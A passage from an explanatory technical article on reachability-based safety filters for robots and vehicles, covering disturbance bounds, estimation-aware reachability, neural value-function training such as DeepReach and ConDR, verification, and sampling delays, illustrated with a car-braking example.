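| 3 | 66.7 m | 150 m |
| 4 | 100 m | 225 m |
| 5 | 200 m | 450 m |
| 6 | no distance is enough | no distance is enough |

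At 20 m/s, raising the disturbance bound from 1 to 2 m/s² adds 10 m to the stopping distance, and raising it from 4 to 5 m/s² adds 100 m. At 6 m/s², the disturbance can cancel the brakes, so only a car that has already stopped is guaranteed to be safe.

The safe set can vanish in practice as well. Wang and colleagues also bounded the errors of their pendulum model by conformal prediction, a standard statistical method that sets a bound from a separate set of test cases. They used 5,000 cases to set a bound meant to cover 95% of errors. The method gave a single bound for all states, so errors in the model's worst regions determined the bound everywhere, and no safe states remained. Such a bound leaves out 5% of errors by design, so it wouldn't have satisfied the lemma either. Bounds that vary with the state, like those from the networks or the Gaussian process, avoid much of this unnecessary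 width because they are wide only where the model is poor.

Engineers can also start with a wide bound and narrow it as data come in. Every change to D requires computing a new V, which is slow for a large system. Herbert and colleagues start from the old V instead of from l, which was 1.6 times faster in their examples. They prove that the result is never too optimistic. If the old V was too high, as it is after the engineer widens D, the computation converges to the exact answer. After the engineer narrows D, the old V is too low, and the computation can stop below the exact answer because the stationary equation has more than one solution. The filter then remains safe but may restrict the system more than the new data justify. Herbert and colleagues prove that this does not happen in several common types of problem.

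## The filter must know the state

Even with the right model and a wide enough disturbance bound, a filter can act too late if its estimate of the state is wrong. In the braking example so far, the filter has looked up V at the car's true distance and speed. A real filter has only estimates computed from wheel sensor, radar or camera data. The simplest approach is to look up V at the estimate as if it were exact, which engineers call "certainty equivalence".

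Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its sensor reads 19. The filter computes p − 19²/10, so it starts braking 36.1 m from the wall, but under the worst permitted disturbance the car needs 40 m. It hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 36.1) = 6.2 m/s. With a correct speed reading but a distance reading 1 m too long, the car would hit the wall at only 3.2 m/s, because the filter would brake 1 m late instead of 3.9 m late. Speed errors also matter more at higher speeds. If the car is doing 30 m/s and the sensor reads 29, the filter brakes 5.9 m late.

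### Why V at an estimate guarantees nothing

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) gives two reasons why certainty equivalence is unsound. First, the true state may already be in the backward reachable tube when the filter acts. In the example, the true V is −3.9 when the brakes come on. Second, the error keeps changing as the machine moves and new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers the error now may not cover it a second later. When a car loses its satellite signal in a tunnel, for instance, its position error grows until the car comes out.

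If the speed reading is never off by more than 1 m/s, the filter can allow for the error simply by adding 1 m/s to every reading. At a reading of 20 m/s, it then brakes 44.1 m from the wall. This works because a higher speed is more dangerous at every distance and full braking is the right response at every speed.

Other machines have no such remedy. As with the unknown tyre grip, V can be positive at every state that fits the estimate even though no single command is safe at all of them. For example, a robot too close to a pillar to stop must swerve left if it is left of the pillar's centre and right if it is right of the centre, but its position estimate may be too rough to show which side it is on.

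An engineer can't simply treat the estimation error as one more disturbance, because the standard game assumes that the controller knows the true state when it chooses u. Lin, Pinto and Bansal point out in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) that dropping this assumption changes the structure of the game.

### Computing V over what the filter knows

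Paudel and Borquez keep the game but change its state. They start from an existing estimator, usually an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a state through noisy measurements. It maintains an estimate x̂ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how large the errors are likely to be and how errors in different variables are correlated. At each moment it also predicts the sensor reading, and the difference between the actual reading and this prediction is called the innovation, e. The estimate changes at the rate the model predicts plus a correction K e, where the gain K is large when the estimate is uncertain and the sensor is accurate.

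The covariance follows an equation of its own. For a single position coordinate with known velocity, the variance s changes as

s' = q − s²/r

where q is the rate at which unpredictable motion adds uncertainty and r is the strength of the sensor noise. The variance settles at √(qr), where the measurements remove uncertainty as fast as the motion adds it.

The method then has four steps.

1. Replace the state by the belief z, which consists of the variables the filter knows exactly, the estimates of the others, and the distinct entries of Σ. Two estimated coordinates add three such entries.
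2. Treat the innovation as a second adversary alongside the disturbance d. Each component of e may take any value up to κ√Sᵢᵢ in size, where S is the covariance that the estimator expects the innovation to have and κ is a number the engineer chooses.
3. Enlarge the failure set by κ times the largest standard deviation of the position error. The margin becomes l(z) = l(x̂) − κ√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the position part of Σ.
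4. Solve the same equation as before, with the control maximising and both adversaries minimising.

The pillar problem disappears because the control now depends only on z, which the filter knows exactly. V also accounts for how the uncertainty will change. For example, an uncertain heading makes the position less certain as the robot drives on, and the equation for Σ includes this effect, although heading uncertainty does not directly enlarge the failure set. If the initial uncertainty and q are zero, the method gives the ordinary V.

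### The theorem and its 98.9%

Suppose V is positive at the current belief. V never exceeds the present margin, so l(z) is positive too, and the estimated position is more than κ√λ from the obstacle. The machine can then be in collision only if the position estimate is off by more than κ√λ. If the error is Gaussian with the covariance that the estimator reports, the chance of this is at most the chance that a chi-squared variable exceeds κ², with one degree of freedom for each position coordinate. In two dimensions that chance has a simple formula:

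P(in collision now) ≤ e^(−κ²/2)

With κ = 3 this is e^(−4.5), or 0.011, so the machine is outside the failure set with probability at least 0.989. With κ = 2 this lower bound falls to 0.865. In three dimensions, κ = 3 gives a lower bound of 0.971.

The proof uses little of the formal framework. As Paudel and Borquez remark, the bound holds at any belief outside the enlarged failure set, whatever happens next. The game supplies a fallback that keeps the belief outside that set, provided the innovations stay within their limits.

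### Three simulated tests

The first test is a pursuit game between two vehicles that both move at 0.75 m/s and collide if they come within 0.25 m of each other. The evader knows the pursuer's relative heading but has to estimate its relative position. The pursuer sees the true state and turns in the most dangerous direction. Paudel and Borquez deliberately made the noise large, so that three standard deviations of the position estimate settle at 0.67 m, more than twice the collision radius. They ran 7,500 five-second simulations for each filter at each of three initial variances.

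They compared the new filter with the ordinary one, two versions of it that add a fixed margin, and a "belief barrier" filter, which applies a hand-written safety condition to the estimate and its covariance.

| Filter | Collisions, initial variance 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.05 | Runs in which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 28.0% | 25.4% | – |
| Ordinary V at the estimate | 30.4% | 26.9% | 24.3% | 20–23% |
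| Ordinary V, margin of 0.67 m | 10.7% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 47–77% |
| Ordinary V, margin of 0.82 m | 7.2% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 53–86% |
| Belief barrier | 7.7% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 51–76% |
| Estimation-aware V | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 91–100% |

The ordinary filter is hardly better than no filter, because the pursuer is usually too close by the time it intervenes. Fixed margins help, but corrections to the estimate gradually use them up even when the evader steers as well as it can. The new filter has far fewer collisions and intervenes in nearly every run. Its tube covers on average 13.6 times the area of the ordinary filter's at the smallest variance and 37 times at the largest. Collisions become rarer as the initial uncertainty grows, even with no filter, probably because every run starts 0.3 m outside the new filter's tube, so a larger tube puts the vehicles further apart at the start.

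In the second test, a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane flies toward a goal behind an obstacle, in the worst permitted wind. Its position is estimated by an H-infinity filter, an estimator designed for worst-case noise, which also gives an upper bound on the covariance. With the ordinary safety filter, the quadrotor collided in 70.8% of 2,000 runs. With the new safety filter, it collided in 1.55% of runs with κ = 2 and in none with κ = 3.

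The third test uses a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and can only steer. A beacon measures its position with noise that grows with distance, and nothing measures its heading. The car starts near the beacon and must pass an obstacle to reach its goal, so uncertainty about its state grows as it drives away. The car collided in 61.3% of 2,000 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the new filter.

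The advantage over fixed margins is less clear in these two tests. A margin based on the typical uncertainty had a collision rate of 0.20% for the quadrotor with κ = 3 (four of 2,000 runs) and 0.15% for the car (three runs). The new filter had no collisions, but zero in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.19%, so these results don't clearly show that it is safer. A margin based on the largest uncertainty also avoided every collision, but it changed the car's steering in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the new filter. The typical margin changed the steering by less in total than the new filter did. The new filter's main benefit may therefore be that nobody has to guess the right margin in advance.

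### How a 98.9% guarantee allows 2.5% collisions

In the pursuit game, the theorem guarantees 98.9% safety for κ = 3. This guarantee is pointwise, meaning that it limits the share of runs that are in collision at any one instant. It is therefore consistent with the result in the table that, at the smallest variance, 2.5% of runs had a collision at some point in 5 seconds.

The two can differ widely because different runs can collide at different moments. When the vehicles meet head-on, they approach each other at 1.5 m/s and cross the 0.5 m wide collision zone in a third of a second. If 1.1% of runs were in collision at every instant, and each collision lasted that long, about 17% of runs would collide at some point. With shorter collisions, the share could be even larger. The 2.5% is well below 17%.

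A passenger cares about the whole trip, which requires a trajectory guarantee that, with a stated probability, no failure occurs at any time during the trip. Paudel and Borquez call this the stronger goal and say they do not establish it. Adding up the pointwise probabilities gives a useful bound only over a few instants.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use conformal prediction, which Wang and colleagues tried on their pendulum model, to obtain a guarantee over a finite horizon. They collect calibration runs in which they know the true state, and treat each run as one data point by recording its largest estimation error at any sampling time. With 99 runs and a permitted failure rate of 5%, they take the 95th smallest of these errors as a bound. The estimation error in a new run then stays within this bound at every sampling time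 with probability at least 95%. They extend the bound to the gaps between samples using a limit on how fast the error can grow, and account for the extended bound in the reachability computation.

The method needs no Gaussian assumption, but the new run has to come from the same process as the calibration runs, with the same controller. This is awkward because the filter is part of that process, and its design depends on the bound that the calibration runs are supposed to provide. The 95% is an average over runs and may be lower for runs that start in a difficult place.

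In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) use the same statistical idea to extend the guarantees of belief barrier filters, previously only pointwise, to finite horizons. They tested their controller on a real robot that worked out its position by bumping into walls.

### What the estimator has to get right

The new method replaces the condition "the filter receives the true state" with several weaker ones. The most demanding is that the estimator is consistent, meaning that Σ is the true covariance of its errors. If the real errors are 1.5 times as large as the estimator reports, a nominal κ of 3 is really a κ of 2, and the guarantee drops from 98.9% to 86.5%. If they are twice as large, it drops to 67.5%. The guarantee still holds if Σ is an upper bound on the true covariance, so an engineer can inflate Σ. The pursuit simulations don't test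 the consistency assumption, because the estimator used the same noise levels as the simulator.

The theorem also requires Gaussian errors. An extended Kalman filter replaces nonlinear equations with linear approximations, so its errors are only roughly Gaussian even when the sensor noise is exactly Gaussian.

The limits on the innovation are another idealisation. Real measurement noise has no upper limit, so a single large surprise can push the estimate further than the game allows. Over longer periods the limits are pessimistic, because random surprises partly cancel while the adversary's all push the estimate in the same direction. Paudel and Borquez expect the pessimism to dominate, which seems plausible, but they don't prove it.

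Finally, the belief has many more variables than the state. The pursuit game grows from three variables to six and the Dubins car from three to nine, so Paudel and Borquez approximate V with DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the reachability equation. Where they could check the network against a grid, it labelled 4% to 8.5% of the tube as safe, a dangerous error. The error was largest at the smallest variance, where the filter also had the most collisions, although those runs started closer together. They trained the network over a horizon of 1 second but ran the pursuit game for 5, so the certificate would not have covered a whole run even without these errors.

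### Bounds that hold with certainty

Some engineers avoid probabilities by assuming a hard limit on the estimation error. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) requires a single control that is safe for every state compatible with the measurement. This is the correct order of maximum and minimum, and it rules out the mistake with the pillar, but such a control may not exist. Dean and colleagues mention that engineers often relax the condition so that the computation always returns an answer, but a control that uses this relaxation no longer has the guarantee.

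van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, prove that a usable control always exists under their assumptions. Their filter predicts where the estimate will go under a fallback and surrounds that path with a tube wide enough to contain the true state. If the tube avoids the failure set and ends in a region that the fallback can hold, the machine is safe for all time. The proof assumes bounded sensor noise and a known limit on the estimation error, and the model contains no disturbance.

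The general formula gives a tube width that grows exponentially with time. For the braking car, it multiplies the initial error by e⁴, or about 55, over a 4-second stop, so a speed error of 1 m/s would require a margin of 55 m. The real effect of that error over 4 seconds is at most 4 m. An engineer can derive the smaller figure by hand for a machine this simple, but may have only the general formula for a complicated one.

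Lin and colleagues take a different route with a method called RoVer-CoRe. They fix the controller and join it to the sensor and the estimator to form one closed system, whose only inputs are the disturbance and the estimation error:

x' = f(x, π(x̂), d), with x̂ = x + e

Here π is the controller and e is now the estimation error, which must stay within a given bound. Because the controller is fixed, there is no u to optimize, so it no longer matters that the controller can't observe the true state. The Hamiltonian has only a minimum, over d and e, and the usual software can compute V. This analysis would find the crash that began at 36.1 m if it were applied to the rule "brake when p̂ ≤ v̂²/10" with speed errors of up to 1 m/s.

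RoVer-CoRe only checks a given controller and does not find the best one, although an engineer can check many and keep the safest. Lin and colleagues also tested it on a simulated rover that navigates by camera in the dark, with an error bound that grows until the rover turns on its headlights. Random testing, with 10,000 simulated runs from each starting state, missed many states from which some permitted sequence of errors leads to a collision. RoVer-CoRe found these states and produced the sequences. It also calculated the longest time the rover can safely drive before it needs its headlights.

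### When the sensor is a camera

All these methods need a bound on the estimation error or a distribution for it. For a speed sensor, an engineer can get one from the device's physics and calibration. When the sensor is a camera, a neural network estimates the state from the image. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes errors from such networks that vary with viewpoint and range and follow no known distribution.

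Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing and a network that estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. No theory bounds the network's errors, so they measured them on test images from a flight simulator. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of those measured. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the proof failed for the original controller but succeeded for others with different settings. The proof does not cover a run with even one larger error, and the percentage describes only the test images.

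That last restriction is the more serious one. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) identifies it as a weakness of earlier work on safe control with cameras, where the error bounds come from images like those in the training data and may not hold for others. For example, a test set from clear days does not bound the errors in fog. *ATOM-CBF* widens the safety margin when the network appears uncertain, and claims only empirical support on unfamiliar images. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) warns that using one worst-case bound for all conditions can instead make a machine far too cautious where its camera works well.

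*VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path and a controller together, so that a robot can favour places where its perception is accurate. In a benchmark with a small self-driving car, it was safe in every run, compared with 93% of runs for an earlier method. Even with these results, its guarantee holds only if the supplied bound on the perception error is valid.

For some scenes, no useful bound exists. Dean and colleagues assume that the state can always be recovered from the image, at least in principle. A glass door and an open doorway can break that assumption by producing the same image. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a limit on what any filter can achieve when its measurements do not fully distinguish the situations it must handle. Here, the filter has to treat the glass door and the open doorway alike. It can stop the robot every time, which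 is safe but keeps it from going through open doorways, or let it drive on and eventually hit the glass. A better network would not help, because the image does not contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but a sonar sensor would, because it detects glass.

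## The value function must be computed accurately and applied in time

The car's value function, V = p − v²/10, came from a few lines of algebra. Most machines have no such formula, so a computer has to approximate V. The theorem's fourth condition requires that the approximation never exceed the true value, so even a small overestimate voids the guarantee.

### Why a convergent solver can still be unsafe

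A solver is convergent if its error shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer. It is sound, in the sense the fourth condition requires, if the V it computes never exceeds the true V on the grid in use. The standard grid solvers are convergent, but that doesn't guarantee they are sound on the one grid a filter uses.

Suppose the robot must swerve left or right around a pillar, staying at least 0.5 m from the pillar's centre, and can move at most 0.45 m sideways before it gets there. If it starts at a sideways distance |y| from the centre, it can pass at most |y| + 0.45 m from it, so V = |y| + 0.45 − 0.5 = |y| − 0.05. A robot that starts within 5 cm of the centre line will hit the pillar.

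Now suppose the grid has points at y = −0.1 and y = 0.1 and stores the correct value, 0.05, at both. The filter interpolates between them, so it uses 0.05 at y = 0, where the true value is −0.05, and treats a doomed robot as safe. With grid points at −0.01 and 0.01, the interpolated value at y = 0 is −0.04, which is still too high but has the right sign. A finer grid reduces this error, but the interpolated value still errs on the unsafe side.

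The error comes from the kink at y = 0, where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Interpolation happens to be safe for the car and the wall because braking distance curves upward with speed, so interpolating linearly between two speeds overestimates the braking distance.

An engineer could make any solver sound by subtracting its largest possible error from V, but would first need a bound on that error. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) point out that kinks cause inaccuracies even in high-order numerical schemes, and that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be. Mitchell and colleagues could measure their solver's error only because they chose a game they could solve by hand.

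### What a grid costs

Refining the grid also quickly becomes impractical. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used 81 points per axis to compute a reference solution for a collision game with three state variables. The table shows what the same resolution would require for larger systems.

| State variables | Grid cells at 81 points per axis | Growth in cells when the spacing is halved |
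|---|---|---|
| 3 | 531,441 | 8 times |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 64 times |
| 13 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 8,192 times |

At four bytes per cell, one copy of the six-variable grid takes up more than a terabyte. Thirteen variables are enough to describe a quadrotor's position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate, but no computer could store a thirteen-variable grid at the same resolution.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) reports that researchers have used grids for systems with up to seven variables by making the grids very coarse, but that numerical errors then build up quickly.

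Engineers can sometimes split a large problem into smaller ones, but this can label some unsafe states safe. Bansal and Tomlin describe a game with nine state variables in which one vehicle pursues two others. The usual shortcut computes a tube for each pair of vehicles and combines the results. The combined tube misses the unsafe states in which one pursued vehicle can escape only by hitting the other.

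### A network trained on the equation

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network V_θ that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Nobody has to supply correct values for training, because the equation itself shows how wrong the network is. At randomly sampled states and times, the training procedure reduces

|min { ∂V_θ/∂t + H(x, ∇V_θ), l(x) − V_θ(x, t) }|

The quantity between the bars, called the residual, is zero everywhere for the true V. A second term makes the network match l at the final time T, which rules out useless solutions such as the constant −7 in the earlier example. Training begins at the final time and gradually works backwards. Since the residual contains slopes of V_θ, Bansal and Tomlin built the network from sine functions, whose slopes vary smoothly. With other common choices, the error was about ten times as large.

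On a collision game with three variables, DeepReach put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the tube's boundary after 16 hours of training. Training on a six-variable description of the same game took 17 hours and gave similar accuracy, and training on the nine-variable pursuit took 20 hours. The computation required depends mainly on how complicated the shape of V is, so extra variables that don't complicate the shape add little.

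Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that a network's inevitable errors make a theoretical guarantee difficult. One reason is that training checks the residual only at sampled points, about 65,000 per round. Arranged as a grid, these would give 40 points per axis in three dimensions but only about two in thirteen. Even 100,000 rounds with fresh points would give fewer than six per axis in thirteen dimensions.

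The other reason is that training treats overestimates and underestimates of the value alike. Suppose a network learns V = p − v²/12, which implies that the car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, 6.7 m less than it really needs. At that speed, H is −20 + (20/6) × 5 = −3.3, so the residual is −3.3. A network that learns 46.7 m, which is 6.7 m too long, has a residual of +3.3. DeepReach penalises the two equally, but only the first network makes the car hit the wall. In the tests by Givens and colleagues, DeepReach's value was above the true one at 34% of states in the three-variable game and 53% in the six-variable version.

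Better sampling helps with the first problem. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, concentrate training on trajectories that only just avoid failure, such as those where the car ends with its bumper touching the wall. The method finds states where the machine touches the boundary of the failure set while moving parallel to it, then follows the equations of motion backwards from there. For a racing car with eight state variables, the failure rate after a short training run was 30%, compared with 66% for uniform sampling, which counted some unsafe states as safe. After longer training, the failure rate fell to 8% and the advantage over uniform sampling shrank. An exact solution could not be computed with eight variables, so Dallas and colleagues compared the shape of the safe set with the one produced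 by a larger network trained for longer, which has errors of its own.

### Corrections after training

Engineers can also accept the trained network and correct its output. Lin and Bansal (2024) do this with scenario optimisation and conformal prediction, two ways of inferring a bound on the error from random tests. In the simplest version, an engineer runs 688 random simulations and records the largest error. If errors above that size made up more than 1% of cases, the chance that all 688 runs would miss them would be below 0.1%. Conformal prediction lets a few tests exceed the bound but requires more tests.

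Li and colleagues (2025) instead learn a value function that is Lipschitz continuous, so a check at one state can also cover nearby states. Givens and colleagues object that both methods enlarge the unsafe region by the size of the worst violation without changing the training that produced the violation.

### Training toward the safe side

ConDR, short for Conservative DeepReach, changes the training itself. It aims for a subsolution, a function that satisfies the reachability equation as an inequality on the safe side. In the notation used here, a subsolution W satisfies

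∂W/∂t + H(x, ∇W) ≥ 0 and W ≤ l

at every state and time.

If such a function W is smooth, a short argument shows that it never exceeds V. At each moment the controller can choose the control that attains the maximum in H, and no permitted disturbance can then make W fall. W therefore never drops below its starting value, and the margin l, which is at least W, never drops below that value either. Since V is the largest minimum margin that any control can guarantee, W ≤ V. This is the comparison principle, which also holds for functions with kinks.

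A trained network will satisfy the inequality only approximately, so ConDR aims for a version with a safety margin ε:

min { ∂V_ε/∂t + H(x, ∇V_ε) − ε, l(x) − V_ε(x, t) } = 0, with V_ε(x, T) = l(x)

Under best play, V_ε must now rise by at least ε per second wherever it is below l. An error in the residual smaller than ε still leaves the network on the safe side. Givens and colleagues prove that, with τ = T − t for the time remaining,

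V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

The upper bound follows from the comparison principle. The lower bound holds because V − ετ satisfies both shifted inequalities, and V_ε is the largest function that does. For the car, V_ε is exactly V − ετ. With a horizon of 4 seconds and ε = 0.5 m/s, the filter would brake 2 m early.

ConDR enforces one of the two inequalities exactly. It computes V_θ as l minus τ times a quantity that is always positive, so V_θ can never exceed l, whatever the network has learned. ConDR enforces the other inequality only through training, which penalizes the network wherever ∂V_θ/∂t + H is less than ε. A network that labels every state unsafe could avoid that penalty, so ConDR adds a term that requires at least one of the inequalities to be nearly tight.

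Givens and colleagues tested the filter without this term and without the margin. The network labeled every state unsafe, and the filtered vehicle collided in 35% of runs, about twice as often as with no filter. The filter was overriding constantly, probably with a control based on meaningless slopes. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only runs that start with V_θ above 0, because no run did.

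The paper also shows how to correct an imperfect network. If V_θ ≤ l and ∂V_θ/∂t + H ≥ −δ everywhere, then under best play V_θ falls by at most δ per second, and the same argument gives

V_θ ≤ V + δτ ≤ V + δT

A filter that treats a state as safe only when V_θ is above δT therefore satisfies the fourth condition. For the network that learned p − v²/12, with speeds up to 20 m/s and a horizon of 4 seconds, the worst violation is 3.3 m/s, which occurs at 20 m/s. The correction is therefore 13.3 m, and the filter brakes 46.7 m from the wall. This is safe, but 6.7 m earlier than necessary, because the correction assumes the violation stays at 3.3 m/s for the whole stop, when it shrinks as the car slows.

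Another theorem uses ε to cover errors in the model. If V_θ satisfies the inequality with margin ε under the modeled Hamiltonian, and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modeled one by at most ε everywhere, then V_θ is also a subsolution for the real system. This relaxes the inclusion condition slightly. For the car at 20 m/s, a disturbance that exceeds its bound by 0.1 m/s² changes the Hamiltonian by 0.4 m/s, so ε = 0.4 m/s would cover it.

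All these corrections grow with the horizon. Every ConDR experiment uses a horizon of one second, but the car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s. A guarantee for all time would need an argument that does not add a correction for ε or δ with each second.

### What the experiments found

Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with DeepReach and with MADR, a variant of DeepReach that also learns from simulated runs controlled by a planner. They sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time for each of four systems and counted how often the network violated either inequality.

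| System | State variables | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative positions | 3 | 25% | 49% | 1% |
| Two vehicles, absolute positions | 6 | 52% | 50% | 3% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 49% | 48% | 3% |

This is a large improvement, and most of the remaining violations are small. ConDR also mislabelled fewer unsafe states as safe. In the six-variable game, it mislabelled 0.06% of the tube, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach.

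The collision tests used starting states that the reference solution had shown to be safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. The pursuing vehicle either turned straight toward the other one or followed a learned strategy meant to be the worst case.

| Game and pursuer | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, direct pursuit | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
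| 3 variables, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| 6 variables, direct pursuit | 14.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 6 variables, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

In the six-variable game, the collision rates of 2.1% and 7.8% amount to about 25 and 94 collisions in 1,200 runs. Both versions describe the same two vehicles, so the higher rates with six variables probably come from V being harder to learn. So few unsafe states are mislabelled that wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The filter also computes its override from the slopes of V_θ, which can be wrong even where the value is nearly right. Givens and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

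In the three-variable game, raising DeepReach's threshold was not enough to match ConDR. DeepReach needed a threshold of at least 0.03 to avoid all collisions, and then intervened 60–80% more often than ConDR. The evidence for a difference between the methods is weaker with six variables. When the thresholds were set so that both methods mislabelled the same share of unsafe states, their unsafe regions were almost the same size, although ConDR still had fewer collisions at every threshold.

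The simulations agreed well with the theorem on model errors. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the other vehicle slower by the same percentage, without changing the filter's model. Collision rates stayed roughly constant until the change was about as large as the margin ε, so with ε = 0.02 the filter tolerated a change of about 2%. With ε = 0, ConDR failed almost as quickly as DeepReach.

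### The missing one per cent

The correction δT requires a bound δ on the violation everywhere. To estimate δ, Givens and colleagues sorted the 200,000 sampled violations from smallest to largest and took the 198,137th. This is 137 places past the 99th percentile, or about three standard deviations of the sampling error. With 99.9% confidence, the violation is below this value on at least 99% of the distribution they sampled from.

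This guarantee is based on sampling and doesn't limit the violation in the other 1%, but the comparison argument holds only if the violation is limited there too. In the six-variable game, the estimated δ is 0.033, so the filter subtracts 0.033 from V_θ over the one-second horizon. Suppose the violation reaches 2 per second somewhere in that 1%. If a vehicle spends a tenth of a second there, its value can fall by 0.2, about six times the correction.

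The percentage describes states drawn uniformly at random, so it doesn't show that 99% of runs are safe. A vehicle doesn't visit states at random, especially when an opponent is steering it toward the worst ones. The true tube in the three-variable game fills only 8.6% of the state space, so a region with 1% of the space's volume could cover much of the tube's boundary, where the filter acts. Givens and colleagues say that finitely many samples give only a probabilistic estimate, and they do not call the corrected tube a formal certificate.

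A larger sample would shrink the unchecked share but never remove it, so the proof would still have a gap. With ten million samples instead of 200,000, for example, an engineer could aim for 99.99%.

### Checking every state at once

To close the gap, a program has to prove the inequality for whole regions of states. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a formula with a range and computes a range certain to contain the result. For the car's true V, the Hamiltonian is −v + (v/5) × 5, which is zero at every speed. For speeds between 19 and 20 m/s, interval arithmetic puts the first term between −20 and −19 and the second between 19 and 20, so the sum is between −1 and 1. This range is correct, but it doesn't prove that the sum is at least zero.

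The exact V is the hardest function to verify in this way because it satisfies the inequality with no margin. A margin makes the proof possible. For V_ε, the program succeeds once the speed ranges are no wider than ε. With ε = 0.02 m/s and speeds up to 40 m/s, that takes 2,000 ranges. If six variables each needed 2,000 ranges, the program would have to check 6.4 × 10¹⁹ boxes. The network was supposed to avoid this exponential growth in the number of variables.

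Better methods need fewer boxes. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses tools that enclose a network's output between two linear functions, valid for every input in a box. Linear bounds keep track of the v that both terms of the car's Hamiltonian share, so they would show that the terms cancel. But *GUARDIAN* applies these bounds to a network that estimates the state, and verifying V would also require bounds on its slopes.

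Solanki and colleagues have proved a bound of this kind for a learned value function. An SMT solver searches the whole region for a point where the residual exceeds a chosen limit. If it reports one, which may occasionally be a false counterexample, they train the network further near that point and search again. If it proves that no such point exists, the true V lies within a known distance of the learned one.

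Solanki and colleagues tested the method on a system with two variables, position and speed, much like the car without a disturbance. The network had 16 neurons, and the horizon was one second. The solver first proved an error limit of 0.30. It then found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds, but proved that limit after the network had more training. Proving 0.243 took another 92 minutes, and the attempt to reach 0.219 failed. They say their solver limits the size of network they can verify, and DeepReach's network is much larger, with three layers of 512 neurons.

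In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) verified networks for nine standard control tasks. Their method proves that every state labelled safe lies outside the failure set, and that from every such state some control keeps the machine among the states labelled safe. These two properties are enough for safety, even if the network approximates V poorly.

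They found that verifying a fairly small network for a four-variable system can take more than two hours, and that the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of variables. In higher dimensions, counterexamples also become rare, and so hard to find and remove. Training on those that are found tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes to nothing. Their models contain no disturbance, so these proofs do not cover the game against the wind that the theorem describes.

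The two lines of work complement each other, because ConDR supplies the margin that a verifier needs and the verifier would supply the missing bound. Givens and colleagues did not try combining them, and their largest network, for 13 variables, is far larger than any that Solanki and colleagues verified.

### Acting between two readings

The fifth condition requires the override to act in time. The theorem assumes that the filter monitors V continuously and can change the control at any instant. But a computer reads the sensors at intervals, takes time to calculate, and holds its command until the next one is ready.

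At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m during a delay of 0.1 seconds. If the filter does not allow for the delay, braking starts 38 m from the wall instead of 40 m, and under the worst disturbance the car hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 38) = 4.5 m/s. The filter needs a larger margin if the ordinary controller is accelerating during the delay. If the throttle adds up to 3 m/s² and the disturbance adds its 1 m/s², the car can cover 2.02 m in 0.1 seconds and reach 20.4 m/s, from which it needs 41.6 m to stop. The filter should therefore act 43.6 m from the wall.

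Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, computes this allowance for general systems. Engineers usually add a threshold to V by trial and error. Borquez instead expands the tube to include every state from which the machine could enter it within one sampling period Δt. During that period the ordinary controller is in charge and might do anything, so the computation lets the control as well as the disturbance push toward failure. It solves

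min { ∂V'/∂t + min over u, min over d, of ∇V' · f(x, u, d), V(x) − V'(x, t) } = 0

backwards from V'(x, Δt) = V(x). The original V takes the place of l, the horizon is one sampling period, and the maximum over u has become a minimum. Existing solvers can do this with almost no changes. The filter overrides when V' is at or below zero.

Borquez tested the method on a simulated robot that drives at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles. The filter had the true state and an exact model, and the ordinary controller ignored the obstacles. The table gives the number of safe runs out of 100.

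| Sampling period | Original tube | Expanded tube |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

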